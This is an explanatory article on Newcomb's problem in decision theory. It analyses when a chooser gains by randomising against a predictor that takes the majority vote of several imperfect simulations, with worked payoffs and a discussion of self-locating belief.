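# Randomised choice in Newcomb's problem against a predictor that runs several imperfect simulations

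## Newcomb's problem and prediction by simulation

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational person should choose. A chooser faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and keeps whatever is inside. Earlier, a predictor studied the chooser and forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. The chooser knows all of this except the forecast, and knows that the predictor is usually right.

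The physicist William Newcomb came up with the puzzle in 1960 but never published it. According to Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, he discussed it at length with philosophers and physicists, and his own answer was to take only the opaque box. The philosopher Nozick (1969) published the first discussion of the puzzle in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. He remarked that almost everyone finds the right answer obvious, but that people split about evenly over which answer it is, as they still do. Most of the debate concerns choosers who settle firmly on one box or on two, but a chooser could also let a weighted coin decide. Whether that is a good idea depends on how the predictor makes its forecasts.

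### The payoffs and the two theories

There are two possible choices and two possible forecasts, so there are four possible payoffs:

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Chooser takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Below, M stands for the million that may be in the opaque box and K for the sure thousand.

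In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Neal (2026) sets out the conditions for a proper Newcomb problem. The predictor fills the boxes before the chooser's final deliberation, and nobody can change the contents afterwards. The chooser plays once, cares only about the money, and values every extra dollar equally. The predictor is right with the same probability R whether the chooser takes one box or two. The last condition, which is easy to overlook and rather hard to satisfy, is that nothing else the chooser knows (that they live in Paris, say, or hated their decision theory course) should change how likely they think the prediction is to be right, given what they choose.

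Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should choose the act you would be gladdest to learn you had chosen. In practice, you work out the expected payoff of each act using the probabilities you would hold if you learned that you had done it. Take R = 0.9. A one-boxer then has a 90% chance of finding the million:

one-boxing: R × M = $900,000

A two-boxer gets the thousand for certain, plus the million in the 10% of cases where the predictor got it wrong:

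two-boxing: (1 − R) × M + K = $100,000 + $1,000 = $101,000

So under EDT the chooser should take one box, by a wide margin. The margin shrinks as the predictor gets worse, but slowly. One-boxing is ahead whenever R × M is greater than (1 − R) × M + K. Collecting the terms in R gives 2R × M > M + K, or

R > 1/2 + K/(2M) = 0.5005.

A predictor only slightly more accurate than a fair coin is enough. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979) derives the same threshold in the form (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the small prize to the large one. It also allows the predictor to be better at spotting one kind of chooser than the other, in which case the average of the two accuracies must exceed the threshold. If M were only ten times K, the threshold would rise only to 0.55.

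Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected payoff. The chooser can't affect what is already in the opaque box, so the chooser's probability that the million is there, s, is the same for both acts. One-boxing is worth s × M and two-boxing is worth s × M + K. Two-boxing is therefore $1,000 better for every value of s, and the predictor's accuracy doesn't affect the comparison. In the table, the bottom row is likewise $1,000 higher than the top row in each column. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes Newcomb's problem as a conflict between two principles that both look sound: maximise expected utility (computed with conditional probabilities), and never take an option that does worse in every case.

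So for any R above 0.5005 the two theories disagree, and each side has a decent argument. One-boxers point out that people who one-box get a million and people who two-box mostly don't. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the two-boxers' best reply in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. It involves a friend who helped to fill the boxes and can signal which choice will pay you more. The friend will signal "take both" whether the opaque box is empty or full. According to the reply, since you know this advice in advance, you should follow it even without the signal.

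Nozick presumed that everybody would take both boxes if the predictor's accuracy R were 0.6, but Neal thinks that many people would take one. EDT still favours one-boxing by a wide margin at that accuracy, with an expected payoff of $600,000 against $401,000 for two-boxing. Wolpert and Benford think that the puzzle is underspecified. They argue that the one-boxer assumes the predictor sets the probability of each forecast given the choice, that the two-boxer assumes the chooser picks independently of the forecast, and that the two assumptions can't both hold in the same game. Neal replies that the two-boxer's version, read in this way, removes the defining feature of the problem, which is that the predictor has some skill. A forecast can be correlated with a choice that has no causal effect on it.

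### Two ways to predict a choice

None of the arithmetic so far depends on how the predictor makes its predictions. Neal thinks the method matters a great deal, and it is decisive for the question of randomising.

The mundane method is to sort people into categories. Philosophy students probably one-box at a different rate from accountants, and a predictor with good records could exploit this. In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% one-box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. A predictor that bets on the more common choice in each group correctly predicts 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. To be equally accurate for both, it has to randomise some of its forecasts, predicting one-boxing for everyone in the small group and for a random 14% or so of the large one. It is then right for 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers.

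In a 1992 experiment that Neal discusses, the psychologists Shafir and Tversky told 40 participants that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers. The program didn't exist, and the stakes were about a dollar. 65% of the participants took one box. Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. These figures are probably too high, because they picked the rule using the same 40 people, but they are far above 50.05%.

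But prediction from categories can break the condition that a chooser's other knowledge shouldn't matter. Neal illustrates this with a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger about a game show whose oracle asks one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and her classmates openly favour two-boxing. She takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. The story is meant to make two-boxers look foolish, but this contestant could have worked out before choosing that the opaque box was empty. One-boxing would therefore have been no evidence of a million and would have left her with nothing.

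More generally, a predictor who predicts from categories never looks at the chooser's reasoning, so the chooser's final deliberation doesn't change the forecast, even if it ends in a decision to toss a coin.

The other method is to simulate the chooser. Lewis called simulation the predictive process "par excellence". The predictor makes a replica of the person, puts it in a replica of the situation, and sees what it does. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, or a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus, and it could be good or poor.

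The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that a highly reliable predictor would have to simulate the chooser. In a blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005), Aaronson imagines a chooser who stands in front of the boxes and starts thinking about a summer camp, a camp counsellor and a hidden candy bar. The chooser counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville, Andrew, candy bar", gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. The predictor would have to know about the camp, the counsellor and the candy bar, and that they would come to mind at that moment, to foresee that choice. A chooser could base the decision on any memory or mood, so predicting this one choice reliably is as hard as predicting everything else about the person. Aaronson calls such a task "you-complete", after NP-complete problems, which are as hard as any problem in a large class. The predictor would need a simulation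 detailed enough to be a second copy of the chooser, and then the chooser can't tell whether they are the original or the copy. Aaronson repeated the argument in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). Neal independently reached a similar view in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), which says that the only plausible way to predict accurately is to measure the brain and simulate what it will do.

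Readers of the blog post objected straight away. One pointed out that the predictor has to forecast only one choice, not a person's whole inner life, so modelling a small part of the brain might be enough. Another doubted that people can base a decision on just anything, since their minds are limited. The next day, the first reader added that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor could again predict from a category, because it would only need to check whether the chooser had heard of the solution and accepted it.

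These objections work well against the claim that *any* useful prediction needs a copy. Aaronson more or less grants this in *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, which describes a crude program that guessed which of two keys people would press next and was right about 70% of the time, though one student held it to exactly 50%. The objections are weaker against the claim that near-perfect prediction needs a copy. Some choosers will count letters, and for others the answer will depend on whether a pencil breaks in the middle of a calculation, as in Neal's example. To be right 99.99% of the time, the predictor has to get most of these people right too, and it is hard to see how it could without following their thoughts and surroundings step by step.

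Such a simulation would be possible in principle if physics were classical. In the actual world, nobody can copy an unknown quantum state without disturbing it, so a perfect simulation is impossible, and a good one is possible only if thinking depends on features of the brain coarser than its exact quantum state. Neal tentatively guesses that a predictor could, in principle, create something very like the chooser, but that for some people the simulation would quite often choose differently from the original.

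### Why run more than one simulation

If the simulation is imperfect, the predictor can compensate by running it several times and predicting the majority choice. An odd number of runs avoids ties.

Running several simulations helps only if something varies between the runs. A deterministic program started from the same point gives the same answer every time, so three runs provide no more information than one. Neal suggests that the runs would naturally vary. The predictor can't measure the brain exactly, so it is reasonable to fill in the unknown details at random, differently in each run. The spread of results then reflects what the predictor doesn't know.

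Taking the majority of several runs can be much more accurate than relying on one. Suppose each run has an 80% chance of matching what the real chooser does, and the runs go wrong independently. The majority of three runs is right if all three match (0.8³ = 0.512) or exactly two do (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384), which gives a total of 89.6%. With five runs, this rises to about 94%. These figures depend on the errors being independent. If the predictor has misread some crucial memory and every run inherits the mistake, adding more runs won't help.

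The chooser is a second source of variation. If someone decides by tossing a coin, faithful simulations of them will also toss coins, which may land differently. Neal concentrates on this case and sets aside differences with other causes, such as one simulated chooser getting distracted while reasoning about the decision.

### Choosing at random

Let p be the probability that the chooser takes one box. A pure choice has p = 1 (always one-box) or p = 0 (always two-box). In a randomised choice, the chooser picks a value of p between 0 and 1, then follows the result of a weighted coin or an equivalent device, which doesn't have to be physical. Neal mentions adding up the digits of your phone number and one-boxing if the total is even, which is as good as random if you have no idea of the total beforehand.

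Nozick excluded all this by stipulating that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who randomises. In the usual analyses no such rule is necessary, because randomising has nothing to offer. Each act has its own expected payoff, that payoff doesn't depend on p, and a random mixture of the two acts is worth a weighted average of the two payoffs. An average can't be higher than the larger of the numbers that go into it. With the EDT figures for R = 0.9, a fair coin gives

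0.5 × $900,000 + 0.5 × $101,000 = $500,500,

and every step from there towards p = 1 is an improvement. In the CDT calculation the expected payoff is s × M + (1 − p) × K, and every step towards p = 0 is an improvement. A chooser who is exactly indifferent loses nothing by tossing a coin but gains nothing either, and might as well just pick.

One might hope that simulation changes this, since a simulated chooser tosses the coin too. With a single simulation it doesn't. If the simulated chooser one-boxes with probability p, the predictor fills the box with probability p, and the real chooser can expect

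p × M + (1 − p) × K = $1,000 + $999,000 × p.

Aaronson gives this formula in reply to the suggestion that a coin flip might remove the paradox. Its value is highest at p = 1, and Aaronson concludes that randomness makes no real difference.

A less reliable predictor can lead to the same result. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) describe a predictor that is right 75% of the time because it simulates the chooser only half the time and otherwise tosses a fair coin to decide whether to fill the box. They compare the pure choices *ex ante*, asking which one the chooser would want to commit to before the game begins. One-boxing has an expected payoff of $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000. Their model extends easily to a chooser who one-boxes with probability p. The opaque box is then full with probability 1/4 + p/2,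 so the expected payoff is $251,000 + $499,000 × p, which is again highest at p = 1.

In all of these cases, the probability of finding the million either doesn't depend on p or increases linearly with it. The expected payoff is therefore also linear in p, so it is either highest at p = 0 or p = 1 or the same for every p. If a predictor instead takes a majority vote of three simulated choosers, each of which one-boxes with probability p, the probability that most of them one-box is generally not p and doesn't change linearly with it. A nonlinear function can peak between 0 and 1. Can a value of p strictly between 0 and 1 therefore give the chooser a higher expected payoff against such a predictor than either pure choice?

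## The best probability against a majority of simulations

It can, although against three simulations the improvement is only eight cents. Neal works through the case in which the predictor runs three simulations of the chooser and predicts whatever at least two of them do. The chooser knows that this is the rule. The real chooser and the three simulated choosers all one-box with the same probability p, and each has their own coin, so the way one coin lands is no guide to the others. (A predictor who could foresee the real coin would be a different matter.)

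The calculation is from the point of view of an outside observer who wants the real chooser to get as much money as possible. It does not show whether the choosers themselves would reach the same answer.

### Three simulations

The first step is to find the fill probability q, the probability that the opaque box holds the million. It depends only on how many simulated choosers take one box:

| Simulated choosers who one-box | Probability | Opaque box |
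|---|---|---|
| 3 | p³ | full |
| 2 | 3p²(1 − p) | full |
| 1 | 3p(1 − p)² | empty |
| 0 | (1 − p)³ | empty |

The factor of 3 in the middle rows is there because any of the three could be the odd one out. Adding the first two rows gives

q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

The second step is the payoff. The real chooser gets M whenever the opaque box is full, whichever choice they make, and gets K whenever they take both boxes, full or not. The expected payoff is therefore

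u = Mq + K(1 − p).

To find the best p, look for the point where a small change in p makes no difference to u. The slope of q is 6p − 6p², or 6p(1 − p), so the slope of u is

du/dp = 6M × p(1 − p) − K.

This is zero when p(1 − p) = K/(6M) = 1/6000. The quadratic has two solutions:

p = 1/2 ± ½√(1 − 4/6000), which is 0.999833306 or 0.000166694.

The larger solution is the maximum, since u rises as p approaches it from below and falls after it. At this value, which Neal calls p*, the opaque box is full with probability 0.999999917 and the expected payoff is $1,000,000.08. Always one-boxing gets exactly $1,000,000, and always two-boxing gets $1,000. The smaller solution, one-boxing about once in 6,000 times, is the worst policy available. Its expected payoff is $999.92, because the player occasionally gives up the $1,000 and the predictor almost never fills the opaque box.

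### Where the eight cents come from

A lapse is a rare coin result that makes a chooser who nearly always one-boxes take both boxes. At p*, each chooser lapses about once in 6,000 choices. A lapse by the real chooser earns an extra $1,000. The opaque box is empty only if at least two of the three simulated choosers lapse, so a lapse by just one of them has no effect.

If 12 million people each play once at this value of p, about 2,000 of them will lapse and collect an extra $1,000 each, or $2 million in all. Each of the three pairs of simulations has probability (1/6000)² of lapsing together, so the chance of an empty box is about 3 in 36 million, or 1 in 12 million. About one person therefore loses $1 million. The group comes out about $1 million ahead, or a little over eight cents per person.

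If the predictor runs only one simulation, the same 12 million people still earn $2 million from their own lapses. But each simulated lapse now empties a box, so about 2,000 of them lose the million, $2 billion in total. With one simulation, q equals p, so the payoff is the straight line from the previous section, and the best p is 1.

With three simulations, the earnings from lapses are proportional to the lapse probability, while the losses are roughly proportional to its square. Halving the lapse probability therefore halves the earnings but cuts the losses to about a quarter. So however large M is compared with K, the earnings exceed the losses when the lapse probability is small enough.

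The probability of two-boxing has to be small, though. Against three simulations, the chooser breaks even with always one-boxing at a probability of about 1 in 3,000, and does worse at any higher probability. Two-boxing 1% of the time earns an extra $10 on average but loses $298, because the predictor sometimes leaves the opaque box empty. Choosing by a fair coin has an expected payoff of only $500,500.

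The chooser can get a suitable probability from ordinary dice. If the chooser rolls five dice and takes both boxes only when all five show a six, the lapse probability is 1 in 7,776 and the expected gain is 7.9 cents, most of the maximum possible. With four dice, the lapse probability rises to 1 in 1,296, which is too high, and the chooser ends up $1.01 worse off on average than by always taking one box.

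Neal concedes that eight cents "may seem underwhelming" but thinks it settles a point of principle. Some arguments for one-boxing seem to rest on the intuition that the real and simulated choosers are in effect one person, who must make a single choice. Neal thinks the advantage of randomising refutes this intuition. The extra money comes entirely from cases in which the real chooser takes both boxes while most of the simulated ones take one, so a chooser who was sure that all four must act alike would see no reason to randomise.

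This argument works against the claim that the copies must perform the same *act*, but less well against the weaker claim that they share a *policy*. The calculation gives all four choosers the same p, so changing p changes it for all of them. Someone who sees themselves as choosing one value of p for every copy would have no trouble arriving at p*.

### A test for any predictor

The same comparison can be made for predictors that use other methods. Let q(p) be the fill probability for a chooser who one-boxes with probability p. Always one-boxing has an expected payoff of M × q(1), and randomising has M × q(p) + K(1 − p). So randomising beats one-boxing when, for some p below 1,

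M(q(1) − q(p)) < K(1 − p).

The left side is the chooser's average loss from the predictor being more likely to leave the opaque box empty. The right side is the chooser's average gain from the transparent box. With the usual prizes, the gain exceeds the loss only if each percentage point of probability given to two-boxing lowers the probability that the opaque box is filled by less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

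Randomising is the best choice only if it passes this test and also beats always two-boxing. The second condition is M(q(p) − q(0)) > Kp, and it matters for predictors with little or no skill. If the forecast doesn't depend on p at all, every mixture passes the first test because it sometimes takes the thousand, but fails the second, so the chooser should always take both boxes. Against a majority of simulations, the second condition is easy to meet because someone who always two-boxes never finds the million.

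For a single simulation, q(1) − q(p) is 1 − p, so the first test reduces to M < K, which is false. It also fails for the predictor from the previous section that simulates the chooser only half the time, where the test becomes M/2 < K.

Cooper and colleagues prove a general result that explains both failures. Suppose the predictor's only information about the chooser is a sample of N independent choices, each made with the chooser's own probabilities. The predictor can process the sample in any way and can add randomness. The probability of any given prediction is then a polynomial in p of degree at most N. When N = 1, both this probability and the payoff are linear or constant in p, so the chooser can gain by randomising only if the predictor samples at least two choices.

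However, taking two or more samples doesn't guarantee the chooser a gain. If the predictor ran three simulations and followed one of them at random, q would again equal p. The chooser gains under majority rule because a single dissenting simulation doesn't change the prediction. Near p = 1, q is almost flat, so a small chance of two-boxing barely lowers it.

### Five simulations, or a thousand

If the predictor runs a larger odd number n of simulations and follows the majority, the algebra for q gets long. But the slope of q has a simple form that is easy to derive by considering single votes.

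A simulation is pivotal if its choice decides the prediction, which happens when the other n − 1 simulations are evenly split. The probability of an even split is

C(n − 1, (n − 1)/2) × (p(1 − p))^((n − 1)/2),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. Raise the one-boxing probability of just one simulation by a small amount, and q rises by that amount times the probability that this simulation is pivotal. Raising p does this to all n simulations together, so the effects add up:

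dq/dp = n × C(n − 1, (n − 1)/2) × (p(1 − p))^((n − 1)/2).

For n = 3, the other two simulations split with probability 2p(1 − p), and multiplying this by 3 gives the 6p(1 − p) found above. For n = 1, the only simulation is always pivotal, so the slope is 1.

The right-hand side is the average number of pivotal simulations. Probability theorists call this way of finding a slope the Margulis–Russo formula, and *θ(p_c, ℤ^d) = 0?* (2026) restates it to cover outcomes that a change in one component can make either more or less likely. So it would also apply to a predictor with a more unusual rule than the majority, provided that the simulations are independent.

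At the best p, the slope of q must equal K/M, so the chooser should lapse just often enough to make the average number of pivotal simulations 0.001. The following table gives the solutions for different values of n, with q calculated by adding up the binomial probabilities. The third column is the average amount the real chooser collects from the transparent box, and the fourth is the average loss from finding the opaque box empty.

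| Simulations n | Best p | Collected from two-boxing | Lost to empty boxes | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $0 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| 3 | 0.9998 | $0.17 | $0.08 | $1,000,000.08 |
| 5 | 0.9942 | $5.81 | $1.94 | $1,000,003.87 |
| 7 | 0.9804 | $19.64 | $4.97 | $1,000,014.67 |
| 11 | 0.9456 | $54.42 | $9.45 | $1,000,044.96 |
| 21 | 0.8743 | $125.74 | $12.95 | $1,000,112.79 |
| 51 | 0.7704 | $229.55 | $12.07 | $1,000,217.48 |
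| 101 | 0.7029 | $297.15 | $9.66 | $1,000,287.49 |
| 1,001 | 0.5708 | $429.17 | $3.30 | $1,000,425.86 |

Going from three simulations to five multiplies the gain by more than 40. With five, the opaque box is empty only if at least three simulated choosers take both boxes, so the chooser can take both about once in 170 times instead of once in 6,000. With 101 simulations, the chooser can take both boxes 30% of the time. Each simulated chooser also takes both 30% of the time, but the probability that 51 or more of them do so at once is only about 1 in 100,000.

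So a predictor that runs more simulations is easier to exploit, even though the purpose of running several was to predict better. Both results come from the same effect, which makes a majority of several runs more accurate than one. The Marquis de Condorcet published the general form in 1785 as a theorem about juries. If each juror is independently right more than half the time, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the jury grows.

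Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, give a short proof that also shows how much two extra voters add. Going from n = 2m + 1 voters to n + 2 raises the probability of a correct majority by

C(n, m) × (p(1 − p))^(m+1) × (2p − 1),

which is positive whenever p is above 1/2. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing takes the place of the right answer. Take a chooser who one-boxes with probability 0.9942. Against three simulations, the risk of an empty box costs this chooser $100.78 on average. Two more simulations cut the cost to $1.94, while the average takings from the transparent box stay at $5.81.

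The best achievable payoff therefore always rises with n. If the chooser keeps the p that was best for n simulations, which is above 1/2, the payoff is higher against n + 2 simulations. Choosing the best p for n + 2 can only raise it further.

With more simulations, the predictor can be more certain which choice the chooser is more likely to make. This is what it needs to know about people who have settled on a choice but might get distracted. But someone who randomises on purpose only has to make one-boxing the more likely choice, and the predictor will fill the box as reliably as if they always one-boxed.

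### The limit

For any fixed p above 1/2, q approaches 1 as n grows, so the expected payoff approaches M + K(1 − p). The closer p is to 1/2, the more this is worth. The upper limit is

M + K/2 = $1,000,500.

With enough simulations, the chooser can bring the expected payoff as close to $1,000,500 as they like, but can never reach it. If they one-box with a probability p above 1/2, the opaque box pays at most $1,000,000 and the transparent box adds less than $500 on average. If p is 1/2 or less, the majority of simulations one-boxes at most half the time, so the expected payoff is at most $501,000.

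The chance that the predictor fills the box drops sharply around p = 1/2, so the chooser wants p close to 1/2 but safely above it. How close depends on how much the number of one-boxers varies from one set of simulations to the next. With 1,001 simulations at the best p, about 571 simulated choosers one-box on average, with a standard deviation of about 16. The predictor fills the box if at least 501 do, and 501 is about four and a half standard deviations below the average. With 101 simulations the margin is also about four and a half standard deviations, but each standard deviation is a larger fraction of the number of simulations, so p has to be further above 1/2.

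Overestimating n, the number of simulations, can be expensive. A chooser who one-boxes with probability 0.6 against 1,001 simulations can expect almost exactly $1,000,400. If there are only 101 simulations, the majority two-boxes about 2% of the time, and the expected payoff drops to about $979,500. Underestimating n costs much less. Someone who plans for three simulations and faces 101 still gets the million, but misses out on most of the extra $287 that the best probability for 101 simulations would add on average.

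The chooser also has to be nearly certain that the predictor runs more than one simulation. Suppose it runs one with probability ε and three otherwise. Each lapse then costs the chooser at least ε × M on average, because a single simulation has no others to outvote it. The lapse earns K, so randomising is worse than one-boxing unless ε is below K/M, which is one in a thousand. The same bound holds if the alternative is 101 simulations, or any other number. The case for randomising therefore depends heavily on Neal's assumption that the chooser knows the predictor's method. A chooser who was 99% sure of the majority rule, and thought the remaining 1% was a single simulation, should take only the opaque box.

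### Smaller prizes and larger gains

The gain against three simulations is tiny mainly because the million (M) is so large compared with the thousand (K). When K is much smaller than M, the best lapse probability is roughly K/(6M) and the gain is roughly K²/(12M), so dividing M by ten multiplies the gain by about ten.

Neal mentions that some writers set M at only 100 or 10 times K, perhaps because it is hard to believe that anyone values the millionth dollar as much as the first. Let M be $10,000 and K still $1,000. The best p against three simulations is then 0.9830, so the chooser lapses about once in 59 times, and the expected payoff is $10,008.43. The gain over always one-boxing is about a hundred times larger than before:

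| Simulations n | Gain when M = $1,000,000 | Gain when M = $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $0.08 | $8.43 |
| 11 | $45 | $124 |
| 101 | $287 | $341 |
| Limit | $500 | $500 |

The size of M matters much less with many simulations. The limit is half of K in both columns, because a majority vote over enough simulations makes the big prize almost certain, whatever its size.

By contrast, for a chooser who cares less about each extra dollar as they get richer, the million is worth more than a thousand times the extra thousand, because they would already be rich when they collected the thousand. Suppose the chooser has savings of $100,000 and values money by its logarithm, a common assumption in economics. The million is then worth about 2,640 times as much as a further thousand, and the best lapse probability against three simulations falls from about 1 in 6,000 to about 1 in 16,000. Randomising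 is still better than always one-boxing, but by even less.

When the two prizes are similar in size, though, the advantage is large enough to matter. Cooper and colleagues described such a case in 2024, nearly two years before Neal's paper. Their example is a prisoner's dilemma between twins, Dorothea and Theodora, who have robbed a bank and must each decide whether to testify against the other. Theodora decides twice, and a drug stops her from remembering the first time. Dorothea gets 2 units of utility for testifying and a further 3 for Theodora's silence, but only if Theodora stays silent both times.

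Theodora thinks much as Dorothea does, but is less decisive. Cooper and colleagues show that her behaviour on each occasion is what one would get by simulating Dorothea three times, finding the majority choice, and then following it with probability 5/6 and doing the opposite with probability 1/6. If p is the probability that Dorothea stays silent, the probability that Theodora does so on any one occasion is

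F = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³,

and Dorothea's expected utility is 2(1 − p) + 3F². Always staying silent and always testifying both come to 25/12, or about 2.08. The best policy is to stay silent with probability 0.88, which is worth about 2.19, roughly 5% more than either pure choice.

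## How to choose without knowing whether you are real or simulated

An observer outside the problem can set p* for all four choosers at once. But if the simulations are good enough to have thoughts of their own, a person thinking in front of the boxes could be the real chooser or a simulated one, and they can't tell which from anything they see or remember. Because real and simulated choices have different effects, the chooser needs a self-locating belief, which is a belief about which of several indistinguishable situations they are in.

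### One simulation

Suppose the predictor runs a single simulation. Neal gives the chooser a credence (a degree of belief) of 1/2 in being real and 1/2 in being simulated. If the chooser is real, one-boxing instead of two-boxing costs them K and doesn't affect the opaque box. If they are simulated, there is no money in front of them, but their choice decides whether the predictor fills the real opaque box. One-boxing then gains M for the real chooser. So the causal advantage of one-boxing is

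−(1/2)K + (1/2)M = −$500 + $500,000 = $499,500.

CDT therefore recommends one-boxing. Two-boxing pays more only if the chooser is real, so the usual causal argument for it, that it pays more in every possible case, no longer holds. The predictor's accuracy doesn't change the calculation, because neither effect depends on what the other copy does.

One-boxing is better whenever the credence in being simulated is above K/(M + K), or 1 in 1,001, so the credence doesn't need to be close to 1/2. Someone who is 99% sure of being real should still take one box, with an expected advantage of $9,010.

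EDT also recommends one-boxing, by a margin of $999,000 × R. For an accurate predictor, this is about twice the margin under CDT. Neal explains that CDT counts only the effect of one copy's choice, while EDT also counts what that choice indicates about the other copy. If both copies one-box instead of both two-boxing, the total benefit is 2 × $499,500.

All this assumes that a simulated chooser is conscious. Neal adopts functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. Someone who thinks that a simulation would have no experiences could reason, "I have experiences, so I am real." Neal accepts that for such a person a simulation is no different from prediction by category, and CDT again recommends taking both boxes. But a faithful simulation would reason the same way and also take both boxes, so the real chooser would find the opaque box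 empty. A causal decision theorist can reply that by the time the real chooser decides, they can't change what is in the box.

Cooper and colleagues suggest that choosers should perhaps identify with anything certain to act as they do, even if the predictor never literally simulates anyone. This claim is much more controversial than Neal's, but it would extend the argument to many more predictors.

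### Whose money does a simulated chooser care about?

The $500,000 in the sum is money that a simulated chooser would earn for the real one. The simulated chooser will presumably stop existing soon after choosing and never spend any of it. In a comment under *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, Aaronson stipulates that a simulated chooser wants to maximise the real one's earnings. Neal considers a chooser who, if simulated, wouldn't care about the real person. Such a chooser should decide as though they were real, because if they are simulated, nothing they do matters to them. EDT and CDT then disagree in the usual way.

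Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre, because the two choosers have nearly identical thoughts and neither can rule out being the real one. He also doubts that the indifference is coherent. It requires caring about "me" in a way that excludes people who merely resemble me very closely. But people change from minute to minute, so someone with this attitude would have no reason to care about their own future self. Since decisions affect only the future, they would then have no reason to do anything.

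The comparison with a future self is imperfect because your future self will remember being you, while the real chooser will never remember what the simulated one thought in front of the boxes. Someone who cares about their future self because of such memories could consistently care less about the real chooser. With one simulation, this hardly matters. If a simulated chooser values the real one's money at a fraction w of its full value, and has credence 1/2 in being simulated, one-boxing is better as long as w is above one thousandth. With several simulations, partial concern can cost money, as the next calculation shows.

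### Three simulations

Suppose now that the predictor runs three simulations and follows the majority. There is one real chooser and three simulated ones, so Neal gives the chooser a credence of 1/4 in being real and 3/4 in being simulated. If each of them one-boxes with probability p, how much better is it for one who has just tossed the coin to take one box than two?

If they are real, one-boxing costs K, as before. If they are simulated, their choice changes the prediction only if they are pivotal. The other two simulations split with probability 2p(1 − p), and one-boxing then gains M for the real chooser. The expected advantage of one-boxing is therefore

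−(1/4)K + (3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × M.

A chooser who is willing to follow the coin whichever way it lands must not regret either result, so this expression has to be zero. Multiplying by 4 gives

6p(1 − p) × M = K,

which is exactly the condition that the outside observer found. At p* a simulated chooser is pivotal about once in 3,000 times, so one-boxing is worth about $333 if they are simulated. Weighted by 3/4, that is $250. The $1,000 that one-boxing costs a real chooser, weighted by 1/4, is also $250.

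The match isn't a coincidence. With n simulations, the chooser has credence n/(n + 1) in being one of them, and the expected advantage of one-boxing is

(n × (probability of being pivotal) × M − K)/(n + 1).

The numerator is the slope of the outside observer's expected payoff, calculated in the previous section by adding up the pivotal simulations. The chooser's comparison is this slope divided by n + 1, the number of people who might be making the comparison, so it is zero exactly when the slope is zero.

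The weights matter, though. Against three simulations, a chooser who always splits their credence equally between "real" and "simulated", however many simulations there are, would settle on a two-boxing probability of about 1 in 2,000. This would leave the real chooser about 25 cents worse off, on average, than always one-boxing.

Partial concern for the real chooser causes the same sort of error. It replaces M with w × M in the term for being simulated, which raises the lapse probability to about 1 in 6,000w. A chooser with w = 0.1 would take both boxes about once in 600 times and get $6.68 less on average than by always one-boxing. Randomising this way does worse than always one-boxing once w falls below about a half, so the eight-cent gain depends on simulated choosers caring a good deal about the real chooser's money.

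After the toss, EDT and CDT agree about which act is better, because the value of p carries all the information the chooser has about the other copies. The coins are independent, so the result of the chooser's own toss adds nothing. The probabilities conditional on the act, which EDT uses, therefore equal the unconditional ones that CDT uses. Neal assumes that the other copies use the same p, but adds that it would be enough for the chooser's uncertainty about their values to be symmetrical around p.

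Neal also points out that p* is stable. Suppose the chooser considers raising p to 0.9999. A split between two simulations becomes rarer, and the expression drops to about −$100. Two-boxing then looks better, so the chooser wants to lower p again. At p = 0.9997, the expression is about +$200, and the chooser wants to raise p.

### Causal reasoning also permits a bad answer

A policy is *ratifiable* if you would not want to depart from it, given that you expect to follow it. Many causal decision theorists use ratifiability to test whether a policy is acceptable when the value of an act depends on what you expect to do elsewhere. A pure choice passes if the chosen act looks at least as good as the other, while a randomised choice passes only if the two acts look equally good.

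The expression for three simulations makes it easy to apply the test to any p:

| p that everyone is expected to use | Chance of being pivotal, if simulated | Advantage of one-boxing | Ratifiable? | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −$250 | no | $1,000,000 |
| 0.999833 | 1 in 3,000 | $0 | yes | $1,000,000.08 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 2 | $374,750 | no | $500,500 |
| 0.000167 | 1 in 3,000 | $0 | yes, but unstable | $999.92 |
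| 0 | 0 | −$250 | yes | $1,000 |

Always one-boxing fails the test. If everyone else is certain to one-box, no single simulation can change the prediction, so a chooser's decision affects only whether they get the $1,000, and they would rather take it. Always two-boxing passes for the same reason. If the other simulations will all two-box, a single one-boxer can't get the opaque box filled, so the chooser may as well take both.

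CDT, applied in this way, rules out a policy that pays eight cents less than the best and allows one that pays a thousandth as much. It even allows the worst policy, p = 0.000167, although a chooser would be unlikely to stay there, because below that value two-boxing looks better and p falls to 0, while above it one-boxing looks better and p rises.

The bad answer appears when it takes more than one person to change the outcome. It doesn't appear with only one simulation, because that simulation is always pivotal. The advantage of one-boxing is then $499,500 at every p, and always one-boxing is the only ratifiable policy.

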